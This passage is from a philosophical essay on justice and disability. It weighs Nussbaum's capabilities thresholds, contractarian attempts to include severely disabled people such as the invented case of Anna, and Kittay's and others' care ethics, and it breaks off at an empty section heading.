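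If money is short, governments should first move people closer to the thresholds. A government that cannot yet afford secondary schooling for all, for example, should give every child primary schooling. Governments may also give priority to whatever does most to secure other capabilities. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call such things "fertile", and Nussbaum illustrates the idea with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan allowed her to support herself without going back to him, and she could then make friends and take part in politics.

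Nussbaum says that a nation that has set its thresholds sensibly can usually find a way to meet conflicting entitlements. Kerala is evidence for this, since it managed this despite being relatively poor. But she has no general rule for deciding whose entitlement should give way when they can't all be met.

### Equal shares and decent minimums

For some capabilities, a person has enough only if she has as much as everyone else. Nussbaum's clearest example is the vote. A country that gave each man two votes and each woman one would insult women, even if one vote were enough to make a difference. Religious freedom is similar. If employers arrange the working week so that Christians can keep their holy day, but dismiss Jews who refuse to work on Saturdays, Jews have some religious freedom but not enough.

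Nussbaum decides whether an entitlement must be equal by asking whether having less of it implies that a person is worth less. She thinks education may also require equality or something close to it. Housing probably does not, because people in decent homes can live with dignity even if others have larger ones, and she suspects that insisting on identical housing would overvalue possessions.

If everyone in a country reached all ten thresholds but one landowner held nearly all the remaining wealth, the inequality would be unjust under Rawls's difference principle unless it benefited the worst-off. Nussbaum takes no position on inequalities above the thresholds, so on her theory the gap would not be unjust in itself.

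A landowner's wealth becomes unjust if he can use it to reduce capabilities that people must hold equally. Everyone may have one vote, but if he owns the newspapers and pays for every candidate's campaign, the others can hardly take an effective part in politics. Nussbaum holds that people have a right only when they can exercise it, so an equal legal right to vote would not be enough.

The landowner's power also matters if other people depend on his goodwill. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that people need to be able to count on keeping their capabilities, and Nussbaum accepts this. Vasanti's brothers lent her money that they could have demanded back at any time. She later got a loan from a women's organisation. She could do much the same things with either loan, but only the second made her secure. If people eat only because the landowner chooses to feed them, they are in the same position as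 Hume's powerless creatures, who keep what they have by permission.

Nussbaum says we must ask how far each capability is protected from "the whims of the market or from power politics". A constitution that is hard to amend can help, but only where people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges. If such safeguards worked perfectly and also kept the landowner's money out of politics, the others would have no further complaint under her theory as it stands.

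Critics of sufficiency views, which hold that justice is about everyone having enough, consider this a serious gap. One of them, Richard Arneson, doubts that any single line matters as much as these views suppose. Nussbaum can reply that her theory is only partial and that justice may well require more than the minimum. This fairly answers the charge that she approves of inequality above the line, but it leaves open whether the landowner must share with his neighbours.

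### Objections to the list

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen accepted lists of important capabilities but objected to a single fixed list drawn up by theorists without public discussion, because the right list depends on its purpose and on what people learn from arguing about it. Nussbaum accepts that merely comparing countries does not require a fixed list, but she argues that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter, because some are trivial, some are harmful, and some limit others. Her list is open to revision, and she defends its entries one by one. For example, she includes play partly because many women do a full day's paid work and then all the housework, which leaves them no time of their own.

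Nussbaum and Sen disagree less than they seem to, because Nussbaum leaves much of the detail to each nation's politics. They still differ over cases where a fair public debate leaves something out. If citizens decided after full discussion that disabled children did not need schooling, Nussbaum could say that they had violated an entitlement, while Sen would have to find fault with their reasoning.

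Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, raises a different problem about justifying the list. Nussbaum hopes for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with conflicting religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own reasons. Stark argues that the possibility of such a consensus does not justify the principles to everyone who must live under them. Nussbaum thinks the ability to reason is part of human dignity, and Stark argues that respecting it requires principles that people who have it would themselves choose. A hypothetical contract meets this requirement. If Stark is right, Nussbaum needs a better account of why it is legitimate to impose the list on people who can reason, but it would not follow that people who cannot reason have no claim.

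In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who studied under Rawls, questioned the case for measuring capabilities at all. He argued that theorists who judge justice by people's shares of resources can already condemn a town for spending public money on streets and buildings designed only for some people's bodies. He thought the real disagreement was about disadvantages that society did not cause. To compensate people for these, capability theorists must, in his view, rank some natural endowments below others, which he thought demeans the people they want to help.

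Nussbaum's separate thresholds partly answer his objection. Officials need only find that a woman cannot get around town, whatever else she does well. They never have to add up her abilities and declare the total inferior, though they still have to identify her as someone who needs extra help.

Pogge also wants a public standard for comparing institutions, and here his criticism is harder to answer. Capabilities are difficult to observe. A man who did not vote may have been unable to, or may not have cared, and Nussbaum admits that we usually infer what people can do from what they do. She also does not say how to compare a policy that leaves a hundred people slightly below a threshold with one that leaves ten people far below it. Income is much easier to measure, but income figures would not show whether buses have ramps.

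### Choice and responsibility

A government with an official list of what makes life worthwhile might use it to tell people how to live. Nussbaum answers this charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should secure capabilities and leave adults free not to use them. For example, the state should make sure that everyone can eat without stopping anyone from fasting. Arneson thinks this is too permissive about health, and would let governments push people towards healthy lives.

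Nussbaum makes exceptions. The state may compel children to attend school because they need an education to have real choices later. It must also treat people with respect even if they would rather not pay for it. She rejects an imagined scheme in which the government gives every citizen a penny, treats those who hand it back with respect and humiliates those who keep it, even though everyone has a choice. She leaves hard drugs, the sale of organs and dangerous sports mostly to ordinary politics. Her answer deals with the worry about coercion, but taxpayers must still fund the options on the list, including those they consider worthless.

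Nussbaum deliberately begins with what people are entitled to, before she can say in detail who must provide it. Her initial answer is that everyone shares the duty, but she then argues that people should hand most of the work to institutions. If everyone tried to help separately, the result would be confusion, and generous people would end up worse off than others who gave nothing. Someone who had to spend every hour promoting other people's capabilities would also have no life of her own, which would defeat the purpose of the theory.

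Within a country, the duties therefore fall on the legislature, the courts, public agencies and the systems of tax and welfare. This answer is reasonably complete for citizens of a functioning state but much less so across borders, where no institution has comparable authority.

### The right to schooling in court

American courts have sometimes enforced a minimum for people with almost no bargaining power, but they were not always willing to. In 1892 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed Cambridge's public schools to exclude John Watson, a boy whom doctors had diagnosed with mental retardation. The judges cited the effect of his looks and behaviour on other pupils, though they admitted that he was neither harmful nor disobedient.

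Eighty years later, advocates for disabled children won two cases, which Nussbaum describes in her lectures. In Pennsylvania, a federal court issued a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, requiring the state to give children with mental disabilities a free and appropriate education. In *Mills v. Board of Education*, excluded children sued the school system of Washington, D.C. The court ruled that excluding them denied them the equal protection of the law. It rejected the argument that they cost too much to teach, and held that any shortage of school funds must not fall more heavily on disabled children than on others.

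Nussbaum sees in *Mills* the same idea of social cooperation as in her own theory, because the children's right did not depend on whether they would ever repay the cost of teaching them. The ruling was about equality, however, not a fixed threshold. If a court applied the same reasoning in a city where the schools were bad for everyone, disabled children would get only a fair share of a poor education. In 1973, the year after *Mills*, the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's unequal system of school funding and declined to treat education as a fundamental right under the federal Constitution. Nussbaum cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent when she says that schooling may have to be nearly equal to be adequate.

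The children also needed advocates to bring their case and politicians to act on it. In 1975 Congress turned the *Mills* decision into national law with the Education for All Handicapped Children Act. The act gave children with a wide range of mental disabilities an enforceable right to free and suitable schooling, and gave states money to help provide it.

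## Severe disability and attempts to repair contract theory

Congress guaranteed schooling to disabled children whether or not they would ever repay its cost. Gauthier's theory gives no reason to think Congress owed them this, and he was frank about such cases in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Nussbaum quotes his remark that modern medicine makes it possible to transfer ever more benefits to people who lower a society's average level of well-being. Such people, he wrote, are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". He worried less about the old, because they had paid for their care by working earlier in life. He thought the main difficulty was care for disabled people, and said that talk of enabling them to live productive lives is a euphemism when the services they need exceed anything they could produce.

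Gauthier's test based on the average excludes more people than mutual advantage requires. In the earlier example, A and B make 15 units each when they work together. Suppose D joins them, makes 12 and lives on those 12. The average falls from 15 to 14, but A and B lose nothing and have no reason to turn D away. His other test, whether someone needs more than they can produce, fits his theory better. C fails that test because C adds 2 units and needs 8.

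Rawls postpones the claims of disabled people but does not place them outside morality. In lectures published in 1980, he asks us to assume that everyone has enough intellectual ability to play a normal part in society, and that nobody has unusual needs that are hard to meet, such as costly medical treatment. He calls care for people with such needs "a pressing practical question". But he thinks the fundamental problem of justice arises among full and active participants, and he hopes to extend his theory to other people once it works for these participants. In *Political Liberalism* he sets temporary disabilities aside too, although he grants that illness and accidents are part of ordinary life. He draws a line at the minimum abilities a person needs to cooperate normally. Fair equality of opportunity deals with differences above the line, and he leaves the claims of people below it to the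 legislature.

### What redesign can and cannot remove

Social arrangements partly determine which side of Rawls's line a person falls on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised May 2026) contrasts two explanations of a disabled person's limitations. On the medical model, they come mainly from the impairment, while on social models they come mainly from buildings, customs and attitudes that shut out people with that impairment. Hardly anyone defends either model in its extreme form.

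In contract theory, the parties are supposed to design society's institutions, and people's productivity depends on those institutions. A deaf clerk can do very little in an office that conducts all its business by telephone, but she can do the same work as everyone else if the office switches to email. A contractarian who measured her output before the switch would conclude that she was not worth including in the contract, but her low output results from the kind of arrangement that the contract was meant to settle.

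Some limitations remain under any social arrangement. The encyclopedia's examples include many intellectual impairments and fibromyalgia, a painful condition that can drain a person's energy without warning. Jamie Bérubé, a boy with Down syndrome whom Nussbaum discusses, is an intermediate case. At three he had a speech therapist, a massage therapist and a place in an ordinary preschool class. Nussbaum expected him to hold a job eventually, but was sure he would never repay the cost of his medical care and education.

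The cause of a disadvantage does not determine whether anyone owes help with it. A city that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum puts deaf residents at a disadvantage, but this may be fair if they have other art to enjoy and the museum would have cost far more. A state may owe help to the victims of a hurricane it did nothing to cause. So a disabled person can have a claim of justice without showing that society disabled her.

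Another question is how far to redesign society to include people with cognitive impairments. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors compare full inclusion to a family that plays only card games its youngest child can follow. The adults will tire of Go Fish. The encyclopedia entry replies that a society offers many games at once. Some are open to everyone, people can adapt others, and some are too hard for most people anyway. This is a good answer for people who can join in some of the games.

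A harder test is the invented case of Anna, an adult who will never speak or work. She is calm with people she knows and frightened of strangers, and she needs help to eat, wash and dress. In the units of the earlier example, she produces nothing and needs 8.

### Hiding disability behind the veil

Rawls's parties do not know their race, class or sex, so it seems natural to add that they do not know whether they are disabled. People who are blind or deaf, or who use wheelchairs, have both moral powers, and any of us might be one of them. Nussbaum considers this a reasonable proposal, but gives three reasons why Rawls cannot accept it:

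1. **Measurement:** If the state of a person's body counted as well as income and wealth, Rawls would have to weigh money against mobility, and he has no rule for doing so.
2. **Cost:** The parties know that bad backs are common and blindness is rare, and redesigning workplaces for rare disabilities seldom pays for itself.
3. **Severity:** Some people would not be productive however society redesigned its workplaces.

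A generous social minimum would avoid the problem of measurement, as Nussbaum concedes. Her points about cost and severity assume that the parties weigh the expense of including disabled people against the economic return. Parties who did not know whether they were disabled would also consider how bad their lives would be if they needed a ramp and had none. Rawls's parties already reason this way about poverty, and they could accept a ramp that never paid for itself.

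These two points explain why people who know they are not disabled, and who want partners who contribute their share, would not let the veil of ignorance hide disability, though they do not show that the veil could not hide it. Nussbaum thinks Rawls's theory begins this way, since he decides who belongs to the initial group before the veil comes down. Stark's argument that Rawls could drop the assumption of full cooperation is therefore crucial. While he keeps it, the parties know that they represent nobody with a severe and permanent disability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they then have a reason to refuse help to such people, because the help would leave the people they do represent worse off.

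### Insurance against disability

An accident can disable anyone, so even selfish people have some reason to agree on protection in advance. Nussbaum notes that Richard Epstein, who opposes laws protecting disabled people's rights, admits that this makes such laws plausible in one way.

She answers that insurance would bring back the problem of measurement, which she takes to be Rawls's reason for postponing temporary disabilities as well. She also argues that temporary and lifelong disabilities lie on a continuum. Someone who becomes permanently paralysed at twenty has more in common with a person born disabled than with a person who is ill for a week, so it would be arbitrary to insure only against the paralysis. Whether insurance is efficient depends on how likely each disability is, what support costs and how much the insured person could then produce. These facts change over time, which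 seems a good reason to leave insurance to lawmakers.

The changing costs show only that lawmakers should settle the details. Nussbaum similarly allows in a footnote that laws on wheelchair ramps can wait as long as the commitment to meet such needs comes first. Rawls's parties could make that commitment by agreeing that society will insure its members, and they could leave the rates to the legislature.

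A more serious difficulty is that people insure against risks, and adults who know they were born without a disability run no risk of having been born with one. Suppose A and B each face a one-in-ten chance of an injury after which they would need 8 units of care. A fair premium is 0.8 units, which each can easily pay out of 15. Anna is certain to need 8 units, so her fair premium is 8, and she has nothing to pay it with. Ordinary self-interest would not lead A and B to insure her on equal terms. They would do so only behind the veil, where they did not know whether they were Anna.

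### Changing the initial choice

Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, applies Rawls's method to disability rather than disputing Nussbaum's reading of Rawls point by point. He describes the initial choice of principles in three ways, each of which leads to a different set of principles for people with every degree of disability. One set extends Rawls's principles, another comes very close to what Nussbaum recommends, and the third is a hybrid. Richardson admits that this departs from Rawls's intentions, but he argues that the ideal of reciprocity, which was central to Rawls's thought in the 1950s, is not essential to the mature theory.

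All three sets cover Anna, but what she receives depends on which one the parties choose. If they extend Rawls's principles to her, they must judge how badly off she is compared with a poor labourer, which raises the problem of measurement again. If they choose something like Nussbaum's thresholds, they can avoid the comparison, but they then reach Nussbaum's conclusion by a different argument.

Richardson need not be embarrassed that one device can produce such different principles. As Stark explains, Rawls knew that the result would vary with the description of the initial choice, and he proposed to adjust that description and our considered judgments about justice until the two fitted together. But this limits what the repair can prove, because a theorist who already believes that Anna has a claim will describe the choice so that any party might be Anna, and a theorist who doubts it will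 not.

According to the encyclopedia, Nussbaum concedes that Richardson largely avoids the exclusion she objected to, but says he has moved further from Rawls than he acknowledges. She suggests that a theory without reciprocity or rough equality is no longer a contract theory. Whether it counts as one makes little difference to Anna.

Anna cannot choose principles under any description, so someone must choose for her. Nussbaum objects to making the fully cooperating parties her trustees, because Anna would then count only through her relationship to somebody who already matters. A trustee with interests of his own might also put them first. Both objections are much weaker if every party is only a representative, as Rawls emphasised in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Anna's representative would then have the same relationship to her that everyone else's has to them, and would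 have no interests of his own to protect. Philosophers would still have to imagine what the representatives want. According to the encyclopedia entry, stipulating that the parties understand life with a severe disability does not give a philosopher that understanding.

### Guaranteeing a minimum in the constitution

Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, wants a theory to justify both meeting the needs of people who cannot produce what they need to live and adequately compensating the people who do produce it. She therefore keeps Rawls's assumption of full cooperation while the parties choose the basic principles, so that the difference principle still governs how contributors share what they make. She drops the assumption at the next stage, when the parties design a constitution and learn general facts about their society, such as its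 resources. Since the parties now know that they might be unable to cooperate fully, she argues, they will choose a high and comprehensive social minimum.

This would give Anna a constitutional guarantee, so she would not have to wait for lawmakers to weigh her needs against the rest of the budget. If the minimum is 8 units, A and B have 22 of their 30 left to divide. But suppose new machinery lets them make 60. If the parties defined the minimum by need, Anna still gets 8, and A and B can have 26 each. She would share in the growth only if the parties had tied the minimum to what society produces.

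*An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* describes Stark's proposal as one of the few that take account of Rawls's reasons for his assumption. But as the title suggests, the proposal does not fully include non-cooperators, because the parties settle the basic principles and the list of primary goods before they consider anyone like Anna. Nussbaum's objection that the list omits care therefore still holds, although a comprehensive minimum could provide care separately.

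Adam Cureton sees less harm in the delay. According to the encyclopedia, he regards the exclusion of severely disabled people from the original position as part of its idealisation, and holds that it does not make their claims any less urgent or important. A minimum chosen at the constitutional stage could be generous. But the constitution must respect the principles that the parties have already chosen, so if Anna's minimum conflicted with those principles, it would have to give way.

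### Widening contribution and reciprocity

Christie Hartley keeps the requirement that citizens contribute but interprets it more generously. The encyclopedia groups her with Stark, Lister and Sean Aas, who all interpret full cooperation in a way that need not exclude most people with significant physical disabilities. Aas, for example, suggests that people contribute by complying with society's basic institutions. A paralysed man who cannot work still obeys the law and respects other people's property, and others benefit from being able to rely on this.

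It is less clear that Anna complies with anything. She breaks no laws, but neither does a newborn baby. If compliance means following rules one understands, she does not comply. If it only means not getting in the way, even a person in a coma contributes, and the requirement no longer distinguishes between people.

Philosophers could widen the idea again to include what other people gain from knowing a disabled person. Nussbaum cites the literary critic Michael Bérubé, who thinks his son Jamie's classmates get at least as much from Jamie's presence as he gets from theirs. She lists such gains among the benefits of living together but does not make anyone's claim depend on them. If Anna's claim did depend on them, it would be stronger when people enjoyed her company and weaker when she was angry or withdrawn.

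Besides appealing to contribution, Hartley argues that others can adequately represent people with severe intellectual disabilities in a contracting process that is more about building trust than hard bargaining. Anna could then be included without taking part herself, because of how others reach agreement rather than because of anything she contributes.

Widening the idea of contribution also leaves in place the requirement that people have the two moral powers. Harry Brighouse points out that this requirement excludes people whose cognitive impairments prevent them from having those powers. Sophia Wong replies that people with severe intellectual impairments can acquire them with enough social support. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that many such people can work with others to form their own idea of a good life. Someone who has known Anna for years could learn what she enjoys and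 what frightens her, and arrange her days to suit. That might count as helping her form a conception of the good, but it would not give her a sense of justice.

Lawrence Becker thinks that even selfish people who drive a hard bargain, whom he calls the "tough crowd", would accept a broad idea of reciprocity. They know that they and the people they love have, or probably will have, needs and weaknesses, so they would agree to make adequate provision for disability. He suggests that they would add health to the list of basic goods. According to *The Disabled Contract*, a book on severe intellectual disability and the social contract, the most obvious contractarian argument for including people with such disabilities is that everyone else would benefit, and Becker's argument is a version of this.

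Becker's argument covers more than insurance for oneself, because A and B know they are not like Anna but may have a child who is. It protects her less well if she has no family, or if A and B are past having children. Her protection also depends on what the tough crowd means by health. Becker wants it to include the psychological health that goes with "active rational agency", but according to the encyclopedia, hard bargainers are unlikely to be so careful, since some may think of health as little more than physical survival and comfort. The narrow definition would at least get Anna fed and kept out of pain, while the broad one might do less for her than it appears to, because no treatment will give her the kind of agency Becker has in mind.

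### Trust instead of bargaining

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, argue that the problem comes from picturing the contract as a bargain. To bargain successfully, people must be able to present their case, plan a strategy and offer something that others want. But people also make agreements because they trust one another. Silvers and Francis point out that until the nineteenth century, the law did not require each party to a contract to receive something in exchange. The older understanding of contracts made more room for people who bound themselves out of concern for someone else.

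Silvers and Francis adopt the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust. Trusting someone means letting them have power over something you care about, confident that they will not use it to do harm. Baier's example is the handshake, which began as a way for two people to put their weapon hands in each other's control. Almost anyone can trust in this sense. Silvers and Francis say that Sesha, the profoundly disabled daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, clearly trusts people and withdraws her trust when they do not deserve it. Anna can do this too, so she is a participant in her own right, unlike in the other repairs.

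On this view, principles of justice develop over time from practices that let people rely on one another, and nobody has to be able to state them. Silvers and Francis set conditions for a trustworthy arrangement. Everyone it affects must have some standing in its development, people must be able to show how they differ from others without suffering for it, and taking part should strengthen their commitment to one another. They apply these conditions to sheltered workshops, which employed blind and other disabled people separately from everyone else. The workshops paid much less than ordinary jobs, and Congress did not extend minimum-wage protection to their workers. As a result, disabled people lost confidence in the labour system, and employers became less inclined to honour commitments to them.

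Silvers and Francis also respond to the problem that A and B lose nothing when a harmless person distrusts them. B cannot gain or lose anything by how he treats Anna, so A can learn a good deal about B by watching him. If B keeps his commitments to someone who can neither reward nor punish him, A has reason to rely on him too. People who help Anna do not expect her to repay them, but they benefit from living in a society where people are disposed to help. Silvers and Francis call this indirect reciprocity.

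This gives A and B a reason to treat Anna well, but only if mistreating her would damage their trust in each other. A may know from long experience that B keeps his word to his equals and is cruel only to people who cannot retaliate. A would then have little to fear from B, at least until A became weak. Silvers and Francis cite research, reported by Dan Kahan, in which people contributed to public goods when they saw others cooperating and held back when others took advantage of them. This supports a link between trust and being treated fairly oneself, but it is weaker evidence that people withdraw their trust when they see somebody else mistreated.

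The theory also does not specify how much Anna should receive. She might trust a kind carer completely while living on far less than her society could afford. Silvers and Francis acknowledge that trusting people may not press for an equal benefit, and Silvers and Francis also concede that they have not given a full account of exploitation. Nussbaum's thresholds would at least let someone say that Anna has too little. But Silvers and Francis distrust thresholds because they fear officials will look down on people who cannot reach them, or push disabled people into painful treatment to make them more normal. They note that Nussbaum at first called it a tragedy when a person could not attain some of the central capabilities, but later dropped the word.

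Trust also has a lower limit, since Silvers and Francis say in a footnote that people in a deep enough coma or a persistent vegetative state presumably cannot trust. Because they assume that all human beings are moral subjects, they do not conclude that such people are owed nothing. But someone else would have to act for these people, as in the other repairs. Nussbaum's theory does not solve this problem, since it also leaves out people in a permanent vegetative state.

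## Care and dependency as a starting point for justice

The repairs to contract theory are attempts to add people like Anna to a theory that starts with people who can cooperate. The American philosopher Eva Kittay starts with people like Anna instead. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she argues that every society must look after those who cannot look after themselves, and that a theory of justice should address from the outset who does this work and what everyone else owes them.

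Kittay's daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy, seizures and a severe intellectual disability. She cannot speak or read and needs help to walk, eat, wash and dress. Nussbaum adds that when Sesha is ill, she cannot tell anyone where it hurts. Sesha loves music, bathing, good food and company, and hugs the people who care for her. Kittay (2011) wrote in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* that her daughter, then forty, could still grow and develop but would almost certainly remain totally dependent.

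Kittay works within the ethics of care, which grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's research in the 1980s. Gilligan found that many women approached moral problems by asking whom a decision would hurt and which relationships it would break, rather than applying general rules. Other researchers have questioned her methods, but philosophers took up the idea that relationships between unequal people, such as a parent and a child, matter as much to morality as agreements between equals.

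### From dependency to obligation

Kittay (1995) argues that no culture that lasts more than one generation can escape the claims of dependency, because everyone needs care in infancy and may need it again later. Adults need care too. Nussbaum cites a 1998 US Department of Labor estimate that 22.4 million American households, nearly one in four, were caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty.

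Kittay distinguishes this inevitable dependency, such as a newborn baby's, from the kind that social arrangements create and a society can do away with. A lady who relies on her maid could learn to dress herself, and many disabled people who live on welfare could earn a living with the right support.

Kittay explains why dependency creates obligations by drawing on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued in 1985 that we have special duties to particular people because they are vulnerable to our actions and choices. Contract theorists usually trace such duties to agreements, but Goodin treats the duties we take on voluntarily as only one instance of this more general principle. Suppose a driver finds an injured cyclist on an empty mountain road. She has promised him nothing, but on Goodin's view she has a duty to help him because nobody else is there to do it.

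Meeting someone's needs can then make the carer vulnerable too. Suppose Anna's carer, Ruth, could make 10 units by working alone, as A and B each can. Caring for Anna leaves her time to make only 2, and she needs 8 to live. Ruth is now in the same position as C in the earlier example, so A and B have no selfish reason to include her either. She produces too little because she is doing work that somebody had to do, not because she lacks ability.

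Ruth could threaten to stop looking after Anna unless the others gave her better terms. But Anna would suffer first, and the more Ruth cares about her, the harder it is to make the threat. Most people in Ruth's position are women, and many are poor. Kittay and her husband paid a full-time carer for their daughter Sesha, and Nussbaum reports Kittay's unease that the women who do such work earn little and get little respect.

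### What Rawls leaves out

Kittay finds five places where Rawls could have considered dependency but did not. Nussbaum summarises them as follows:

1. His circumstances of justice assume rough equality, so they do not lead us to ask what an adult owes her baby or a parent with dementia.
2. He assumes that all citizens cooperate fully.
3. He understands social cooperation as reciprocity between equals, with no explicit place for people who depend heavily on others.
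4. His primary goods do not include care.
5. He describes free citizens as "self-authenticating" sources of valid claims, meaning that they can make claims in their own right, and so overlooks any freedom that a dependent person might have.

The fifth description also fits carers badly. Ruth makes many of her requests, such as those for a hoist or a night's respite, because of Anna's needs, and she may put her own claims last.

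The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Kittay's critique of Rawls* suggest that Rawls's theory would suit a world containing only working-age adults who are never ill or disabled. But they also quote him as accepting a duty to all human beings, however severely disabled.

### Doulia and the mother's child

A doula looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Kittay adapts the word to name "doulia", the principle that the public should support people who care for those who cannot manage alone. Under this principle, the rest of society owes Ruth at least the 6 units she lacks. That would still leave her with only 8 units, and she could have had 10 by leaving Anna to somebody else. Kittay wants people to be able to give care without undue sacrifice, so Ruth probably has a claim to more than 6.

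This changes the meaning of reciprocity. Ruth helps Anna, who cannot repay her, and A and B support Ruth although she has done nothing for them directly. Kittay justifies their contribution by saying that each of us is "some mother's child". Everyone who reaches adulthood does so because somebody thought them worth caring for when they could give nothing back. If A was worth caring for as a child, so is Anna now, and so is Ruth, who still has needs of her own while she attends to Anna's.

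Kittay also proposes counting the ability to give and receive care among our essential moral powers and adding care to the primary goods. Under her principle for distributing it, people should give care according to their capacity for it and receive it according to their need. She tests doulia against American policy, including the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The act guarantees many workers unpaid leave to care for a relative, which would protect Ruth's job but not replace any of her lost income.

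### Tronto, Held and Engster on care and justice

Kittay wants to keep justice, but she thinks an ethics of care should correct an ethics based on independent individuals and fair exchange. She names Joan Tronto and Virginia Held among the writers who have asked what a society would look like if care guided its policies.

Tronto, a political scientist, treats care and justice as complementary. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she warns that carers may come to think they know best and may attend only to the people near them. She therefore argues that a society needs a theory of justice and democratic debate to decide whose needs it should meet. Held considers care more fundamental than justice. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she observes that people can care for one another without justice, as many families have, but that nobody would survive to claim rights without care. She still wants justice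 to take priority in some areas, such as the courts.

Daniel Engster goes furthest towards making care the foundation of justice. In *The Heart of Justice* (2007), he argues that we have all relied on others to care for us, and in doing so have treated need as a reason for people to help. We therefore contradict ourselves if we refuse to help others whose needs we could meet. In his view, a just government is one that organises and supports this care.

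Held's point about survival does not show that care should take priority over justice. People cannot claim rights without oxygen either, but that does not make oxygen a more basic moral value. Engster's argument is more useful against a contractarian because it tries to derive a duty from something the contractarian has already done. Tronto is right, though, that knowing we must meet needs does not tell us whose needs to meet when we cannot meet everyone's.

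### Bhandary's liberal contract

In *Dependency in Justice*, the philosopher Asha Bhandary (2010) tries to include care within Rawls's contract. She accepts some of Kittay's revisions in modified form, which she thinks would support much of the work of caring for dependents. She rejects the others as incompatible with Rawls and also argues that they would not achieve the inclusion Kittay wants.

In her later book *Freedom to Care* (2020), Bhandary keeps dependency among the circumstances of justice and adds receiving care to the primary goods, but she does not add a third moral power. People with severe cognitive disabilities cannot reason about principles, so she does not represent them directly among the parties. Instead, the parties know that someone in their family may have such a disability. In *Précis*, she describes the result as a two-level contract theory for distributing care fairly.

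Her main tool is the "arrow of care map", which shows how much care each person gives and receives. The map would have a thick arrow from Ruth to Anna and perhaps none pointing to Ruth. It would also show if the women of one ethnic group did most of a city's caring and received little care themselves. Bhandary then sets four conditions for a just society:

1. Everyone receives enough care to survive.
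2. Carers are no worse off because they care for others.
3. Caring is not the job of a social group that is already disadvantaged.
4. Caring is not concentrated among a few people, whoever they are.

These conditions protect Ruth well. A city that paid its carers generously but recruited nearly all of them from a poor minority would still fail the third condition. The theory does less for Anna, because the parties want enough care to survive, and a person can survive for years in an institution where nobody plays her any music. Like Becker's argument, Bhandary's also helps her less if she has no family. Bhandary defends the map's inclusiveness in *A Reply to Clark Wolf, Elizabeth Edenberg, and Helga Varden* (2023). The map can record the care Anna receives, but we still need a principle for deciding when that care is too little.

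### Nussbaum on care and independence

Nussbaum accepts most of Kittay's criticism of Rawls. She agrees that distributing care properly is a central aim of justice and that society must not exploit carers. She also thinks very unequal relationships can be reciprocal, as when Sesha responds with affection to the people who look after her. But she doubts that Rawls could simply add care to a list of goods he designed for citizens with the two moral powers.

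Nussbaum does not add care to her list of capabilities, because she thinks it bears on all of them. Good care keeps Anna healthy, but it also gives her company, stimulates her senses and relieves her fear. The same list applies to Ruth, who may have no time for friends, play or politics. Kittay replies that a theory of capabilities still needs an ethics of care to supplement it, since some people have certain capabilities only when they can depend on another person. Nussbaum could accept this without changing her theory much, because she has already said that good care should support every item on the list.

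Nussbaum and Kittay differ more over independence. Nussbaum wants care to support a person's ability to choose and to control her surroundings, and she expects Jamie Bérubé to live partly on his own one day. Kittay worries that praising independence leaves out people like Sesha, who will never be able to support themselves, even with better laws and ramps. She thinks it also hides the people who do the washing and dressing that make other people's independence possible.

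Each seems right about the person she has in mind. A carer who did everything for Jamie would deprive him of a job and a home he could manage. Training Sesha for a life on her own would waste time she could spend on things she enjoys. Nussbaum's theory can allow for this difference, because she wants care to respond to individual needs. But in her lectures she calls Sesha's abilities "tragically out of step" with those of most human beings. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay says that Sesha has a wonderful life in most ways.

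### Caring for strangers

An ethics based on close relationships may favour people who happen to have them. Sesha has two devoted parents with professional incomes, but another woman with the same disabilities may have nobody. If the duty to care came only from love, that woman would have no claim on anyone.

Kittay answers that people can be disposed to care for strangers as well as for those they love, and that the wider society has a duty to support caring relationships. This allows a sensible division of labour. Ruth should pay special attention to Anna, because she cannot care for Anna well without knowing her. The state makes sure that everyone who needs a carer has one, and its officials have to be impartial so that carers like Ruth can put one person first.

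Carers who cross borders are a harder case. Rich countries employ many women from poor ones to look after their children and old people, and these women often leave their own children behind for years. Kittay originally framed her theory for a single society, but she came to think this was incoherent, because a state cannot consistently promise its citizens the right to give and receive care while relying on foreign workers who have no such right. She concludes that caring societies also need a just global economy. This is a considerable concession, because deciding what those workers' children should get requires an account of fair shares between countries as well as attentiveness to particular people.

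### Goodwill and claims

A critic might say that the ethics of care leaves Anna no better off than Hume's view does. Hume thought that the powerless could hope for gentle treatment but had no right to it, and Anna would still depend on the kindness of Ruth, who may tire of her.

Kittay uses "care" to mean a kind of work, an attitude towards the person who needs it, and a virtue. Nobody can force Ruth to feel affection, but a state can pay for the work, train the people who do it and replace those who do it badly. Kittay argues that care strongly justifies making such provisions entitlements, because it means taking responsibility for another person's flourishing.

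If Ruth leaves, Anna keeps her claim under Goodin's principle because she is still vulnerable. The duty passes to whoever is now able to help, which in a modern country usually means a public agency. Doulia explains this less well because it directs public support towards the carer, so it works best when Anna already has one. A law that gave Anna a claim in her own name would be safer, since someone could enforce it even if every carer had left.

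Kittay says that in the ethics of care, moral harm lies less in violations of rights than in failures of responsibility and responsiveness. This describes well what is wrong when a nurse feeds a patient on time but never looks at her. It is much less useful to a lawyer. Regardless of how their teachers felt about them, the children in *Mills* got into school because a court found that the city had violated their rights.

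### The carer's power

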